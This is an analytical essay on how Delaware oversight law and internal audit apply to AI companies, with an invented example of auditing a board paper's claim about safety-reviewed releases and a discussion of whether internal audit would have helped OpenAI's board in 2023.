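In January 2023, in a suit over sexual harassment at McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight. Stockholders had accused David Fairhurst, the company's former global head of human resources, of ignoring signs of widespread harassment. The court reasoned that directors depend on officers for information and could hardly do their job if officers withheld it. An officer must therefore make a good-faith effort to gather information about his area, which for the chief executive is the whole company, and report red flags to his superiors or the board.

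At an AI company, the head of safety would owe this duty for dangerous test results. As with directors, though, a plaintiff has to show bad faith. An officer who honestly thinks a result is too minor to mention has probably not breached the duty, even if he is wrong.

The duty is also awkward to enforce. In the 2026 Boeing case the stockholders sued thirteen officers as well, and Zurn dismissed that claim without considering what the officers had reported, because most of the directors faced no serious threat of liability and so could decide for themselves whether Boeing should sue its officers. If an officer conceals a problem from the board, the directors he has kept uninformed are the ones who would normally have to act against him.

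### Nonprofits and public benefit corporations

The board that dismissed Altman in 2023 governed a nonprofit without stockholders. Section 141 applies to such corporations unless their charters provide otherwise, so those directors could in principle rely on officers' reports as safely as Boeing's could. The oversight duty should also apply, because it derives from the duty of loyalty, which nonprofit directors owe too, although the leading cases all concern businesses. There are no stockholders to bring a derivative suit, and the state's attorney general is mainly responsible for holding a charity's directors to their duties.

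Anthropic and OpenAI's current for-profit company are public benefit corporations. Directors of such a corporation must balance the stockholders' financial interests against the interests of other people the company materially affects and a public benefit named in its charter. Delaware's general corporation law otherwise applies, including section 141(e) and the oversight duty. The balancing duty gives directors of an AI company more reason to ask about dangers to the public, but it does not prescribe how they find out about them. Stockholders generally need to hold at least 2% of the shares to sue over how directors balanced these interests.

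### What this means for internal audit

None of these rules requires a company to have internal audit. Directors have wide discretion over how to design a reporting system, and those who try in good faith to set up a reasonable one and monitor it have done what the law requires. The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have internal audit (Lipton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026, *Audit Committee Guide*), but that is a listing rule and not part of directors' duties under Delaware law.

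Fear of liability is also a weak motive for going further, since directors rarely lose these cases. The law firm Wilson Sonsini quotes a Delaware judge's remark that "bad oversight is not bad-faith oversight". The distinction between legal and business risk protects directors of AI companies in particular. Zurn cites an earlier ruling that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk. If a safety framework is only a voluntary promise, a court might well treat a departure from it as a business matter. Directors are more exposed where a statute requires the company to follow its framework, as California's now does for the largest developers.

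Stockholders also need evidence before they can sue. The plaintiff in *Marchand* built his complaint from company records he had demanded under section 220 of the corporation statute, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Dismissal of Bad Faith Claim Against Directors*. In March 2025 Delaware narrowed the right to demand records, mostly to formal documents such as minutes and the papers given to the board. Minutes can still show that directors never discussed a subject, which is why Zeberkiewicz and Greco (2020) take *Marchand* as a lesson in documenting deliberations. But stockholders will now usually find it harder to get a worrying test result that management never passed to the board.

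Section 141(e) covers reports from employees, so directors may rely on internal auditors as they do on other staff. But once the auditors have told them that management's account of a model's safeguards is wrong, directors can hardly go on relying on that account in good faith. If the finding also shows that the company is breaking the law, directors who ignore it could be liable.

The 2026 Boeing ruling suggests that directors are not safer if they avoid asking questions. Boeing's directors had received internal audit findings about poor control of tool inventories, but Zurn did not hold these against them because nobody had connected the tools to the missing bolts. She also refused to treat the volume of their reports as evidence of disloyalty. Lipton and colleagues give boards some reason for caution, advising companies to limit audit committee charters to what is necessary and feasible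 because failing to carry out a promised review may count as evidence of carelessness.

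## How does an internal auditor check a report to the board?

Delaware law lets directors rely on a report that nobody has checked, so checks happen only if a company chooses to have them. Internal auditors regard such checks as ordinary work. Under the Chartered IIA's *Internal Audit Code of Practice* (2025), a benchmark for the profession in the UK and Ireland, their scope should include the information that management presents to the board. For major events such as a product launch, they should also assess whether the information behind the decision is "fair, balanced and reasonable". Their job does not include second-guessing the board's decision.

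In an invented example, an AI developer's quarterly paper to its directors includes the sentence "All 12 releases this quarter passed safety review before launch." The company's systems automatically log each model version that goes live, and those logs, which the directors have never seen, list 15 launches in the same quarter.

### Claims and criteria

The auditor starts by breaking the sentence into claims that could each be false: there were 12 releases, each had a safety review, each review ended in a pass, and each pass came before the launch. The sentence also implies that customers received the same version the reviewers passed. Vague sentences are harder to check. If the paper had contained only the phrase "a rigorous approach to release safety", no record could contradict it, and the auditor would have to ask the author what facts it rested on. If the author could not name any, the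 directors would want to know that.

The auditor then needs a criterion for judging each claim. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024), auditors must first assess whether the board and senior management have set adequate criteria. They must use those criteria if they are adequate, and otherwise work out better ones with the board or senior management. Criteria can include laws, company policies, contracts, industry practice and unwritten procedures.

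In the example, the obvious criterion is the company's safety framework. Suppose it requires a review of every new or materially changed model that people outside the company can use. Under that wording, a version built for a single customer counts as a release. It is less clear what "materially changed" means, and the auditor should settle this before she looks at any results, because afterwards everyone will know which reading makes the numbers look good. The Institute of Internal Auditors advises auditors to tell management which criteria they will use and to document what they agree on, which makes the criteria harder to challenge later.

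The auditor often judges a company by rules the company wrote for itself. If the framework requires a review but does not specify what reviewers must do, a ten-minute meeting could meet the requirement. The auditor can tell the board that the rule is inadequate and suggest a better one, perhaps after looking at what other developers require, but she can't impose it.

She also has to set the scope, which for this kind of work is mainly her own decision. The head of product might ask her to leave out versions built for individual customers because another team handles them. That would exclude one of the missing launches in the example. Under the standards, auditors should consider whether such a request amounts to a scope limitation. If it does, and talking to management does not resolve it, the chief audit executive must take it to the board.

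### Evidence from its origin

The head of product could save the auditor time by sending her a spreadsheet with 12 green ticks, but the ticks would come from the person who wrote the sentence she is checking. According to the Institute of Internal Auditors, information is more reliable when the auditor obtains it directly or from an independent source, when other evidence corroborates it, and when it comes from a well-controlled system. So the auditor opens the review system herself, copies the sign-offs and version numbers, takes the launch dates from the deployment logs, and asks some of the reviewers whether they gave the approvals the system records.

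An internal auditor should be wary of relying on the company's own risk specialists, even though their job is to challenge the product team. The Chartered IIA holds that auditors should never rely exclusively on the risk or compliance function when deciding how much testing an area needs. They may test less where that function does good work, but only after evaluating it.

The evidence also has to be sufficient, which under the global standards means that a prudent, informed and competent person could repeat the auditor's work and reach the same conclusions. So she keeps the exact query she ran on the logs, the date she ran it and the period it covered. If management later disputes the number of launches, someone else can rerun the query.

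How much the auditor can check depends on what the company lets her see. Gomez and colleagues sort this information into four types, taken from Homewood and colleagues' work on outside reviews of AI companies' compliance with their safety frameworks. The table applies these types to the example.

| Type of information | What it includes | What it could tell the auditor about the releases | Security risk of giving access |
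|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Who has authority to approve a release | Low |
| Procedural | Written procedures, system documentation, evaluation methods | What a safety review ought to involve | Moderate |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Whether staff follow the procedure when a launch is running late | Medium to high |
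| Technical | Test results, system logs, model weights | Which versions went live, when, and how they did in tests | Highest |

The auditor could use structural and procedural information alone to tell the directors that the company has a sensible review process on paper, but she needs operational information to find out whether people follow it. Gomez and colleagues consider technical information essential for auditing models and the systems around them, but less critical for auditing governance, which they take to include matters such as who makes decisions and what oversight they get.

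The example suggests an exception. The auditor can use deployment logs, which are technical information, to settle whether directors heard about every release, which is a question about governance. She needs only a list of versions and dates, which is far less sensitive than the model weights. A company that denied her all technical information on security grounds would give up a very useful test to avoid a small risk.

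Gomez and colleagues describe how a company can show auditors more sensitive material without handing it over entirely, using secure rooms, tiers of access and monitored sessions with a time limit. They note that OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, time-limited access to the internal reasoning of two of its models. If a company won't provide the technical evidence, they think the auditor should offer only limited assurance, a weaker statement than she could otherwise make, and explain how the missing evidence affects that statement. Under the global standards, she must also decide whether her failure to get the evidence is itself a finding.

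### From the report to the records

To test accuracy, the auditor looks for the record that should support each item in the report. The report gives the number of reviewed releases as 12, so she looks for 12 reviews. She finds them all, and each has a pass, an authorized signature, a date before the launch, and a version number that matches the one in the logs.

If she stopped there, she would tell the directors that she had found nothing wrong. She would get the same result even if she interviewed all the reviewers and had specialists rerun all their tests, because she took her list of launches from the report, and the missing launches are not on it.

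### From the records to the report

To test whether the report is complete, the auditor has to start from a record that would exist even if nobody had written the report. She takes the 15 launches in the deployment logs, looks for each one in the board paper, and finds that three are missing.

Accountants use the same two tests on financial statements, and call them vouching and tracing. A company that wants to look healthy may invent sales and leave out debts. Vouching, which here means checking the listed sales against invoices and delivery notes, can expose the invented ones. It can't reveal a debt that was left out, because the accounts contain no entry to check. For that the auditor needs tracing, which starts from records such as suppliers' bills and checks whether each one appears in the accounts.

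The auditor needs both tests. Suppose the paper had listed all 15 launches and falsely claimed that each had passed review. The auditor would have found no launches missing when she traced them from the logs to the paper. She would have caught the false claims only by checking the paper against the review records.

The test for completeness depends on the record it starts from. If the product team had kept a list of releases by hand and written the board paper from it, the same launches would be missing from both, and comparing them would not reveal the omission. The automatic logs are better because the product team neither writes them nor chooses what goes into them. Billing records are a useful second source because they show which versions customers paid to use. A gap in a series of version numbers is also worth asking about.

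There may be good reasons for the three unmatched launches, so they are not yet a finding. The auditor learns that in the first case, engineers had withdrawn a version because of a fault and restored the same version two days later. The logs recorded this as a launch, but the model had not changed and the framework required no new review. The second launch was a version that the company had trained further for one large customer. The product team called it a customisation and nobody had reviewed it, although the framework plainly covered it. The third was an update that let a model work unattended for much longer, and it went live before reviewers had finished examining it.

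There were 14 releases in the quarter, and 12 of them passed review before launch. The board paper's claim that all of them did was therefore false. The auditor could not have discovered this from the list of 12, because the claim was true of every release on it.

### Earlier drafts and staff analyses

The logs show that the directors did not hear about two releases. To find out how the information got lost, the auditor can compare the final paper with its earlier drafts and with the staff analyses that preceded them. The Chartered IIA wants auditors' access to include board and executive committee papers.

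Suppose a safety analyst kept a table of 14 releases, two of them marked "not reviewed". The first draft of the board paper read "12 of 14 releases passed safety review before launch". The head of product changed this to "all 12 releases in the standard process", because he thought the other two belonged to a different process. Someone in the chief executive's office then cut "in the standard process" to save space. Each editor could defend his change, and perhaps nobody intended to mislead the board. But the directors did not know that two releases had not been reviewed, and the auditor can now show them where that information was lost.

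Comparing versions is also the best way to catch a summary that is accurate but misleading. An analyst might report that a model's safeguards blocked 94% of harmful requests in English and that nobody had tested them in other languages. If the board paper includes only the 94%, the figure will match the test records, but comparing the paper with the analyst's version will reveal the omission. Dates in the drafts can also show that the board was told late. If the analyst marked a release as unreviewed a week before a board meeting and the directors heard about it three months afterwards, somebody should explain the delay.

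Most differences between drafts are harmless corrections or cuts for length. The auditor therefore concentrates on deletions and softer wording, and asks whether a director with a decision to make would have wanted the original. She then asks the person who made the change why. Deciding which changes matter takes judgement, and management may reasonably disagree with her about some of them.

Comparing drafts can reveal only what somebody once wrote down, and staff who know that auditors read drafts may start leaving bad news out of the first one. Checking the report against the test results themselves, where the auditor can get them, is safer because staff have less control over what those results contain.

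### How many items to test

An auditor can look at all 15 launches, but she may also want to know whether staff properly handled 100,000 alerts from a monitoring system. For this she would normally take a random sample. Suppose 5% of the alerts are defective, in the sense that staff closed them without investigating. The chance that one randomly chosen alert is sound is 0.95, and the chance that *n* of them are all sound is about 0.95 multiplied by itself *n* times. For 59 alerts this gives

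1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95,

so a sample of 59 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one defective alert. A sample of 58 falls just short. It makes almost no difference whether the population is 100,000 or ten million, as long as it is much larger than the sample.

A clean sample is weaker evidence than it may sound. If the auditor finds no defects in 59 alerts, she can be fairly confident that fewer than 5% are defective, but thousands out of 100,000 could still be. If one alert in a thousand were defective, a sample of 59 would include a defective one only about 6% of the time, and she would need to sample about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of including one. The calculation also assumes that she recognises every defect in the sample. If she spots only four in five, her chance of finding at least one defect in 59 alerts when 5% are defective falls to 91%. The calculation doesn't apply if the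 team under audit picks the sample.

Suppose management had left one of the 15 launches out of its paper. If the auditor tested five launches at random from the logs, she would have a one in three chance of finding the omission. Even if she tested 14, she would have a one in 15 chance of missing it. The worked example has two unreviewed releases, and a random sample of five would include at least one of them 57% of the time and both less than 10% of the time.

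Sampling suits faults that are common and individually minor, where the auditor mainly wants to know whether a control usually works. It is a poor way to look for a single event that could do great harm. To look for such an event, the auditor should check the full population, which for AI releases will usually be small. The Institute of Internal Auditors advises auditors to consider whether to test everything or a sample, and notes that data analysis software makes full tests easier. If they take a sample, their written plan should state the population, the sample size, the method, and whether they can project the results to the whole population.

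The auditor can combine the two approaches. Matching 15 launches to 15 review records takes little time, so she should match them all. Checking whether a review was done well takes much longer, so she might do it only for the most capable models and a random few of the others.

### Writing the finding

A finding sets the criterion beside what the auditor actually found. It should also give the cause and explain why the gap matters. In the example it might read:

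> The safety framework requires a completed review before any new or materially changed model becomes available outside the company. Fourteen such models went live during the quarter, two of them without a completed review. The paper to the board described only the other 12. The product team's own list of releases excludes versions for single customers, and nobody compares it with the deployment logs. Directors therefore believed that every release had passed review.

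It is better to separate the two findings here. One is that the company released two models without a completed review, and the remedy is to finish the reviews and prevent this from happening again. The other is that the board paper was wrong, and the remedy is to change how the company prepares it. Management could fix either problem without fixing the other. For example, the directors could receive accurate papers while the company kept releasing models without completed reviews.

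Auditors then rate how much each finding matters. According to the Institute of Internal Auditors' practice guide *Communicating Results of Internal Audit Services*, they must consider how likely the risk is and what effect it could have. In the guide's example, staff at a company often save time by not checking invoices against orders and deliveries. The finding might be rated "high" because skipping the check makes errors and fraud more likely, even though the example mentions no actual loss. By the same reasoning, the auditor can give the two releases a high rating without showing that either model has hurt anyone.

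She also has to judge the activity as a whole. The guide offers "satisfactory", "needs improvement" and "unsatisfactory" as one possible scale, and notes that a single serious finding may outweigh several minor ones. If the update that let a model work unattended was the riskiest release of the quarter, the review process failed on the release that most needed review, and a score of 86% for reviewing 12 of 14 releases would be misleading.

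Auditors, too, choose what to pass on. The guide lets them leave low-risk issues out of the formal report and mention them to management informally. This is sensible, since directors don't want a list of minor errors such as missing dates, but it means the auditor's own report could mislead by omission. To limit this risk, the chief audit executive should decide beforehand how to rate findings, so that different auditors would rate similar findings the same way.

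If a final report contains a significant error or omission, the Institute of Internal Auditors requires the chief audit executive to promptly send corrected information to everyone who received the original. She and the board agree in advance on what counts as significant. A board could reasonably hold management to the same rule, so that everyone who had read the sentence about 12 releases would get the correction.

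### Management's response

The auditor takes her draft findings to management before she issues them, partly because she may have the facts wrong. If she had not asked the engineers about the version they withdrew and restored, she would have accused the company of three unreviewed launches instead of two, and the head of product could have used the mistake to cast doubt on her other findings. The Institute of Internal Auditors' practice guide quotes standards that require auditors to work with management to identify root causes where possible, and the guide encourages auditors to aim for agreement on how significant a finding is.

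This cooperation can also weaken a finding. A manager who can't dispute the facts may argue about the rating, and an auditor who has to work with him next year may be tempted to settle for "medium". A record of what changed between her draft and final report gives some protection, since directors could then compare her drafts as she compares management's. If the two sides still disagree, the final report should give both views.

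Management's response should state the planned action, the person responsible and the deadline. In the example, the head of product might promise to complete both reviews within two weeks and to have his team compile future board papers from the deployment logs. A promise to "strengthen the release process" would be as hard to check as the vague sentences the auditor set aside at the start.

### Telling the directors

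Under the global standards, the chief audit executive must communicate results to the board and senior management periodically, and for each audit "as appropriate". She must also understand what the directors expect to receive and when. This wording allows a finding to wait for a quarterly summary that reaches the audit committee weeks later. If an audit finds that a board paper was wrong, the directors who relied on it need to know sooner, and a board that wants this should agree on it with her beforehand.

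The Chartered IIA wants auditors to give the audit committee an independent view of management's reporting on risk, as well as individual findings. This view should cover management's plans for fixing problems and point out significant delays. It can also include problems that no single paper reveals. For example, an auditor who finds that three papers in a year each left out an unfavourable result can tell the directors about this pattern in the company's reporting, even if none of the omissions was very serious.

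Sometimes management accepts the facts but decides to do nothing. Suppose the chief executive agrees that nobody finished reviewing the update that lets a model work unattended. He thinks it is probably safe, and customers now depend on it, so he leaves it in service while the review goes on. Under the Institute of Internal Auditors' procedure, the chief audit executive has to judge whether management has accepted more risk than the organisation is willing to take (its "risk appetite"). If she thinks so, she raises the matter with the managers responsible for the risk and then with senior management. If they do not resolve it, she must take it to the board.

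The auditor is not responsible for resolving the risk. The directors decide how to deal with management, and they may conclude that the chief executive is right, but they will have made a decision that he would otherwise have made for them. The institute suggests that auditors record the risk, management's reasons for not acting, the date of the discussion and the name of the person who accepted the risk. Recording the name seems especially useful because a manager may think harder about a risk if the board will see that he accepted it.

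The procedure has two weak points for an AI developer. It depends on the board having some idea of how much risk is too much, and many boards may never have discussed this for dangers such as cyberattacks by AI agents. A safety framework can partly fill this gap if it names conditions under which the company will not release a model. The steps also take time, during which the model stays in use. The standards give the order of the conversations but leave the timing to each organisation, so a developer would do well to set limits in days.

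### Following up

Management is responsible for doing what it promised, and the auditor confirms that it has. A new written procedure would be poor evidence of change, since the company already had a framework that people did not follow. In the next quarter, she can again compare the deployment logs with the review records and the new board paper. If the two reviews are still unfinished after several deadlines, the chief audit executive may conclude that management has in effect accepted the risk, and can take the matter to the board on that basis.

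### Oral assurances and unrecorded events

These checks work best on written claims about recorded events, but much of what directors learn about a company comes from conversation. If the chief executive tells a board meeting that the safety team is comfortable with a release, the minutes may note only that he "gave an update". An auditor who tries to check the remark months later will have to rely on the memories of people who may each have understood it differently.

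If directors ask for important assurances in writing, the auditor can test them like any other board paper. It also helps if she hears spoken assurances herself. The Chartered IIA holds that auditors should have the right to attend executive committee meetings and other important decision-making forums, such as the board's risk committee. She would still not hear a private telephone call between the chief executive and one director.

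Events that nobody recorded are harder still to detect. The comparison with the deployment logs found the missing releases because the company's systems log every launch. If an engineer had given a business partner access to an unreleased model by a route that leaves no entry, the logs, the review records and the board paper would all match, and the directors would still not know about it. Likewise, comparing maintenance records with board papers would not have revealed that Boeing's workers had opened the door plug.

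Auditors depend on people to learn of events that were never recorded. Gomez and colleagues regard operational information, such as interviews and walkthroughs, as the only way to detect a gap between written procedures and what staff do. An auditor who sits with the engineers during a launch may see them use a shortcut that no document mentions. Schuett suggests that internal audit could also be a contact point for whistleblowers. The auditor learns of an unrecorded event only if somebody shows it to her or tells her about it, so her failure to find one is weak evidence that none occurred.

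### Scientific judgements

Suppose the board paper states that a new model would give little help to a novice trying to make a biological weapon. The auditor can examine the evidence for the statement and ask whether any of the researchers disagreed and how their objections were handled. But she cannot check whether the statement is true by comparing it with a record, because it is an inference from limited tests, and competent scientists may draw different conclusions from them.

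The value of the auditor's work here depends heavily on whether she can recognise ineffective practices, a dependence that Schuett lists among the limits of internal audit. Someone trained in finance might confirm that a test of dangerous capabilities followed the written procedure without noticing that the test was too easy to be informative. The company can bring in outside specialists to work with her, which Gomez and colleagues think offers the best balance of independence, expertise and security. Directors may find the specialists' second opinion very useful, but the auditor should not present it with the same confidence as a count of launches.

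### Reports between audits

An audit describes how things stood when the auditor did the work. Gomez and colleagues report that organisations typically audit high-risk areas once a year, but that an AI company can change a great deal in that time. Anthropic, for example, doubled its staff to 1,300 by 2025. New teams may not follow the processes that the auditor tested. A board that receives four papers on releases each year could find that the auditor has checked only one.

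More frequent audits are possible, but they take up the time of the same safety staff who do the reviews. Gomez and colleagues also describe rapid reviews outside the normal plan, for example in response to a deployment decision made without the required safety sign-offs. These take six to eight weeks, which is quick for an audit but too slow for directors who have to vote on a release the following week.

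A program could do some of the checking by comparing the deployment logs with the review system every hour and alerting the auditor whenever a model went live without passing review. In the worked example, it would have caught both unreviewed releases on the day they happened. Gomez and colleagues warn that such continuous auditing needs investment, maintenance and digital skills that many audit teams lack, and that somebody then has to audit the audit tools. A program is also much better at matching two lists than at judging whether a summary misleads directors.

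For judgements of that kind, the auditor could pick papers at random without announcing which. Suppose she examines one quarterly paper in four and always finds a misleading statement if there is one. A manager who misled the board every quarter for two years would have about a 90% chance of getting caught, which might well deter him. But a manager who did it only once, to get a dangerous model released, would have only a 25% chance of getting caught. The auditor therefore needs to check every high-stakes paper before the directors vote.

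## Would internal audit have helped OpenAI's board in 2023?

Any answer is a judgement about what would have happened, and two people with good reason to claim that internal audit would have helped have avoided doing so. Schuett, who argues that AI developers need internal audit, treats Altman's dismissal as a cautionary example but writes that it is difficult to tell "what, if anything" an audit function would have changed. He advises readers to treat the reports of Altman's dishonesty with some skepticism, and concludes only that a gap between what executives and directors know can be extremely consequential. Four days after the dismissal, Pugliese (2023), the head of the Institute of Internal Auditors, wrote in *Voice of the CEO* that it was too early to say what role internal audit had played at OpenAI, or even whether the company had any.

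Much more is public now, but Schuett's caution still holds because the public accounts lack the documents an auditor would have wanted most: the Deployment Safety Board's approvals, any written legal advice about GPT-4 Turbo, and whatever Altman declared to the company about his outside interests.

### The allegations one by one

This section generously assumes that OpenAI had a competent internal audit team by early 2022, with access to the company's records and a direct line to the non-executive directors. The table gives a judgement on what that team could have done about each matter if the allegation is true.

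| Alleged non-disclosure | Records an auditor could have used | Would a routine audit have covered it? | When it would probably have surfaced | What the board could then have done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch of ChatGPT, November 2022 | Launch plans, deployment logs, board agendas | Only if a rule set out which launches directors must hear about | A missing rule: before the launch. The launch itself: perhaps no sooner than on Twitter | Require notice of public launches |
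| Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund | Regulatory filings, the fund's legal papers, his declarations of interests | Very likely | At a yearly check of executives' interests, before summer 2023 | Ask him to transfer control, and stop treating him as independent |
| Two of three GPT-4 enhancements lacking approval, winter 2022 | The safety board's decisions, OpenAI's board papers and minutes | Likely, if the audit plan included safety approvals | Within a few months, perhaps before GPT-4's release | Hold back the two enhancements, and ask for written proof in future |
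| Test of GPT-4 in India | Microsoft's launch records, the safety board's list of approvals | Doubtful, because Microsoft ran the test | When an employee spoke up | Ask Microsoft to explain, and tighten the rules for partners' tests |
| GPT-4 Turbo and the lawyers' view, autumn 2023 | The safety board's file, written legal advice, Kwon's own account | Likely for the review, but not for Altman's remark to Murati | Before launch if auditors checked every release, otherwise after the dismissal | Order a review, or establish that the model did not need one |
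| What Altman told Sutskever about McCauley's opinion of Toner | None, unless he put it in writing | No | Not through an audit | Compare notes, as the directors did |

Altman's ownership of the Startup Fund is what internal auditors would most likely have caught. They commonly check executives' declared interests against public registers, and regulatory filings named him as the fund's owner. The comparison might have taken an afternoon. It would not have shown that he stood to gain, and OpenAI maintains that he did not. But the directors could have learned of his ownership from the auditors instead of a dinner guest, and could have asked him to give up control long before OpenAI made the change in 2024.

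Toner discovered the problem with the GPT-4 enhancements herself by asking for proof, so an auditor would have helped mainly by finding the cause. The auditor could have asked who first supplied the figure of three approvals, and perhaps learned whether Altman had invented it or repeated a colleague's mistake, which outsiders still don't know.

The Indian test is a harder case because the best records belonged to Microsoft. OpenAI's auditors could have demanded them only if the contract between the companies gave them that right. Otherwise they would have had to rely on luck, like the director whom an employee stopped in a hallway. Internal audit could have improved the odds a little. Schuett thinks that staff may trust internal auditors with such a concern because they are independent of management, and that confidentiality is less of a problem because the information stays inside the company.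 An employee who knew about the test but never met a director could have told the auditors.

An auditor would have had trouble saying what management did wrong when the board wasn't told about the ChatGPT launch. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, Toner told the court she "was used to the board not being ... informed about things". Her complaint is serious, but an auditor needs a requirement to judge it against. A commenter on a forum post, *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member): "We learned about ChatGPT..."*, suggested looking at what else the board discussed. If its meetings covered trivial matters, leaving out ChatGPT would be striking, but a board that met once a year to review the finances might not expect to hear about it. If OpenAI had no rule about which launches the board should be told of, an auditor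 who read the agendas could have pointed out that gap months earlier, without knowing that ChatGPT was coming.

### Conversations that left no record

Much of the case against Altman concerned what he said in private. Murati testified that she worried about him "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", Khaleej Times reported. An auditor might find such a contradiction by chance if she interviewed both people about the same decision, but she would not normally ask executives what the chief executive had told them privately. If she did, she would be conducting an investigation, and Altman would probably have heard about it within days.

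The GPT-4 Turbo episode is partly an exception. Altman's alleged remark to Murati may have left no trace, but it concerned whether the lawyers had cleared the model to skip the review, which an auditor could check. An auditor examining the release would have asked Kwon as a matter of course. Sutskever never asked him, and said in the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript* that he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

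Internal audit might have helped the directors most in the autumn of 2023 by asking questions for them. They were afraid that their own questions would alert Altman, so they asked very few people. An auditor who asks the legal team the same questions about every release arouses much less suspicion. The answers might also have helped Altman. If the agreement with Microsoft really did exempt a faster version of an existing model, the directors would have learned that one of the memo's more alarming sections was weaker than it looked.

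### Did the directors lack information about safety?

The evidence does not support the view that the board dismissed Altman because it had been kept from learning about a dangerous model, although three of the six matters in the table concern safety reviews. Over the weekend after the dismissal, the company told employees that the decision had nothing to do with its safety practices and followed a "breakdown in communications", according to Fortune (2023). WilmerHale later reached much the same view, adding in the summary OpenAI published that the directors had expected Altman's removal to ease "internal management challenges".

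McCauley's testimony fits this. She said the board had "buckets of concerns", which The Mendocino Voice lists as resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior leaders had raised. None of these concerns was that a particular model was unsafe. The published accounts also don't establish that the two enhancements, the Indian test or GPT-4 Turbo hurt anyone.

The directors still saw safety as a reason they needed a chief executive they could believe. McCauley also described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board was providing meaningful oversight at a time when the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher". Schizer, the nonprofit expert on Musk's side, made a similar connection. Assuming that the facts put to him were true, he called it unacceptable for Altman not to give the board complete and reliable information, and he described safety as a core part of OpenAI's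 mission. But the case is not evidence that better information would have stopped a harmful release.

Schuett does suggest one way internal audit might have affected safety at OpenAI in this period, though it has little to do with Altman's candour. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and improvements before it released GPT-4. Schuett thinks internal auditors would plausibly have found flaws in some of the risk assessment methods. If the flaws were serious, the auditors would presumably have reported them to the board, and the company might have delayed the release by weeks or months to repeat the work. This is also guesswork, but it concerns how good the tests were, which the directors hardly mentioned in their public complaints.

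### Information, proof and power

Directors dealing with a chief executive can lack information, proof or power. They lack information if they don't know about something that matters. They lack proof if they believe it but can't establish it well enough to convince others or to be sure themselves. They lack power if they can establish it but others can undo whatever they decide.

OpenAI's non-executive directors were short of information, proof and power, mostly at different times. In 2022 and early 2023 they lacked information about the fund and the Indian test. By October 2023 they had heard a great deal, but much of it was second-hand and came from a few executives. After 17 November they could neither persuade the staff nor make the dismissal last. Internal audit directly addresses missing information and helps somewhat with missing proof, but it gives directors no new powers.

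The main argument that internal audit would have helped is that it could have given the board independent evidence. Sutskever described his memo as an attempt to "paint a picture" from many small pieces of evidence, and he relied heavily on Murati for them. To illustrate the weakness of this with invented numbers, suppose a director thinks a claim in the memo is as likely to be false as true, and that Murati would be three times as likely to make the claim if it were true as if it were false. Hearing it from her raises the probability to 75%. If Sutskever then repeats it, the probability should stay at 75%, because he has added no evidence of his own. But if an auditor finds a record that would be ten times as likely to exist if the claim were true, the probability rises to about 97%. An equally strong record against the claim would instead lower it from 75% to about 23%.

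Internal audit could also have given the board documented findings earlier. WilmerHale, a well-staffed law firm, took about three months to investigate these events thoroughly, from 8 December 2023 to the following March. Directors trying to act before Altman noticed could not have spent that long investigating. Internal auditors would have done some of the work as events happened, so the board might have had a file of dated findings by the autumn of 2023.

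That file would have included Altman's replies, since auditors ask management to respond to each finding. He would have had a chance to answer, which the directors never gave him, according to WilmerHale. The directors could also have checked each of his innocent-sounding explanations and compared it with the others.

Finally, an audit finding would have given the directors evidence they could share. Their public statement gave no examples, and they could hardly have shared private complaints from colleagues who still had to work together. A finding that management reported three safety approvals when the file contained only one would not have exposed anyone who had confided in them. It might have persuaded some executives and made Microsoft's leaders hesitate, although there is no way to test this.

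Pugliese goes a little further and suggests that OpenAI might have avoided the dismissal if communication between executives and directors had been better structured or monitored. He runs the auditors' professional body, so he has a stake in the idea, and he gives no details of how it would have worked.

### Reasons to doubt it

Internal audit would have given the board another inside source, but it already had several. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were all directors when ChatGPT launched, and all three presumably knew it was coming, yet other directors learned of it on Twitter. Sutskever and Murati later told the non-executive directors far more about Altman's conduct than a routine audit would have. The advantage of an internal auditor is that she has a duty to report what she finds, whereas Sutskever could wait, and by his own account did, until he thought the board was ready to hear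 him.

An audit finding in 2022 would have gone to the earlier board, which Sutskever considered too friendly to Altman to act. Those directors might have accepted Altman's explanation and done nothing more.

The audit team might have been weak. OpenAI had about 770 employees in November 2023, so it would probably have employed only a handful of auditors. Schuett notes that internal audit has traditionally had a strong financial focus. A new team might well have spent its first year on payments, contracts and perhaps executives' interests, so it would have been more likely to find the fund than the missing safety approvals. It would also have needed Altman's cooperation. Schuett's conditions for good audits of technology include support from senior management, enough time, and trust between auditors and the people they examine, and he expects AI developers to fall short on several of them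 at first.

An internal audit team would have needed directors who understood its role and were around to defend it from pressure, such as attacks on its budget. OpenAI's board was not well equipped to do this. Pugliese observes that the directors who dismissed Altman appeared to have little background in corporate governance, and that a more diverse board could have brought experience in audit, risk management and compliance. Sutskever testified that he saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings, and that he did not think Toner attended every meeting in person.

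But the most serious objection is that the board had too little power. By the weekend after the dismissal, Altman's side could credibly threaten to take most of the company to Microsoft. GUBERNA's *The OpenAI saga*, a commentary for company directors, attributes the board's untenable position to the threat by some 90% of employees to resign. Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026) treats the affair as a warning that the mechanisms for overseeing AI companies may be weaker than they appear, and distinguishes having a legal right to intervene from using it. OpenAI's directors did use their legal right, but they could not make the dismissal last.

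The behaviour of the two best-informed executives supports this reading. Sutskever thought Altman should be dismissed for what his memo described, and Murati had supplied most of the memo's screenshots. Yet Murati wanted Altman to stay, and within days Sutskever signed the employees' letter to keep the company alive. If Sutskever could sign while still believing what he had written, an audit report probably would not have stopped hundreds of employees with shares to sell from signing it too.

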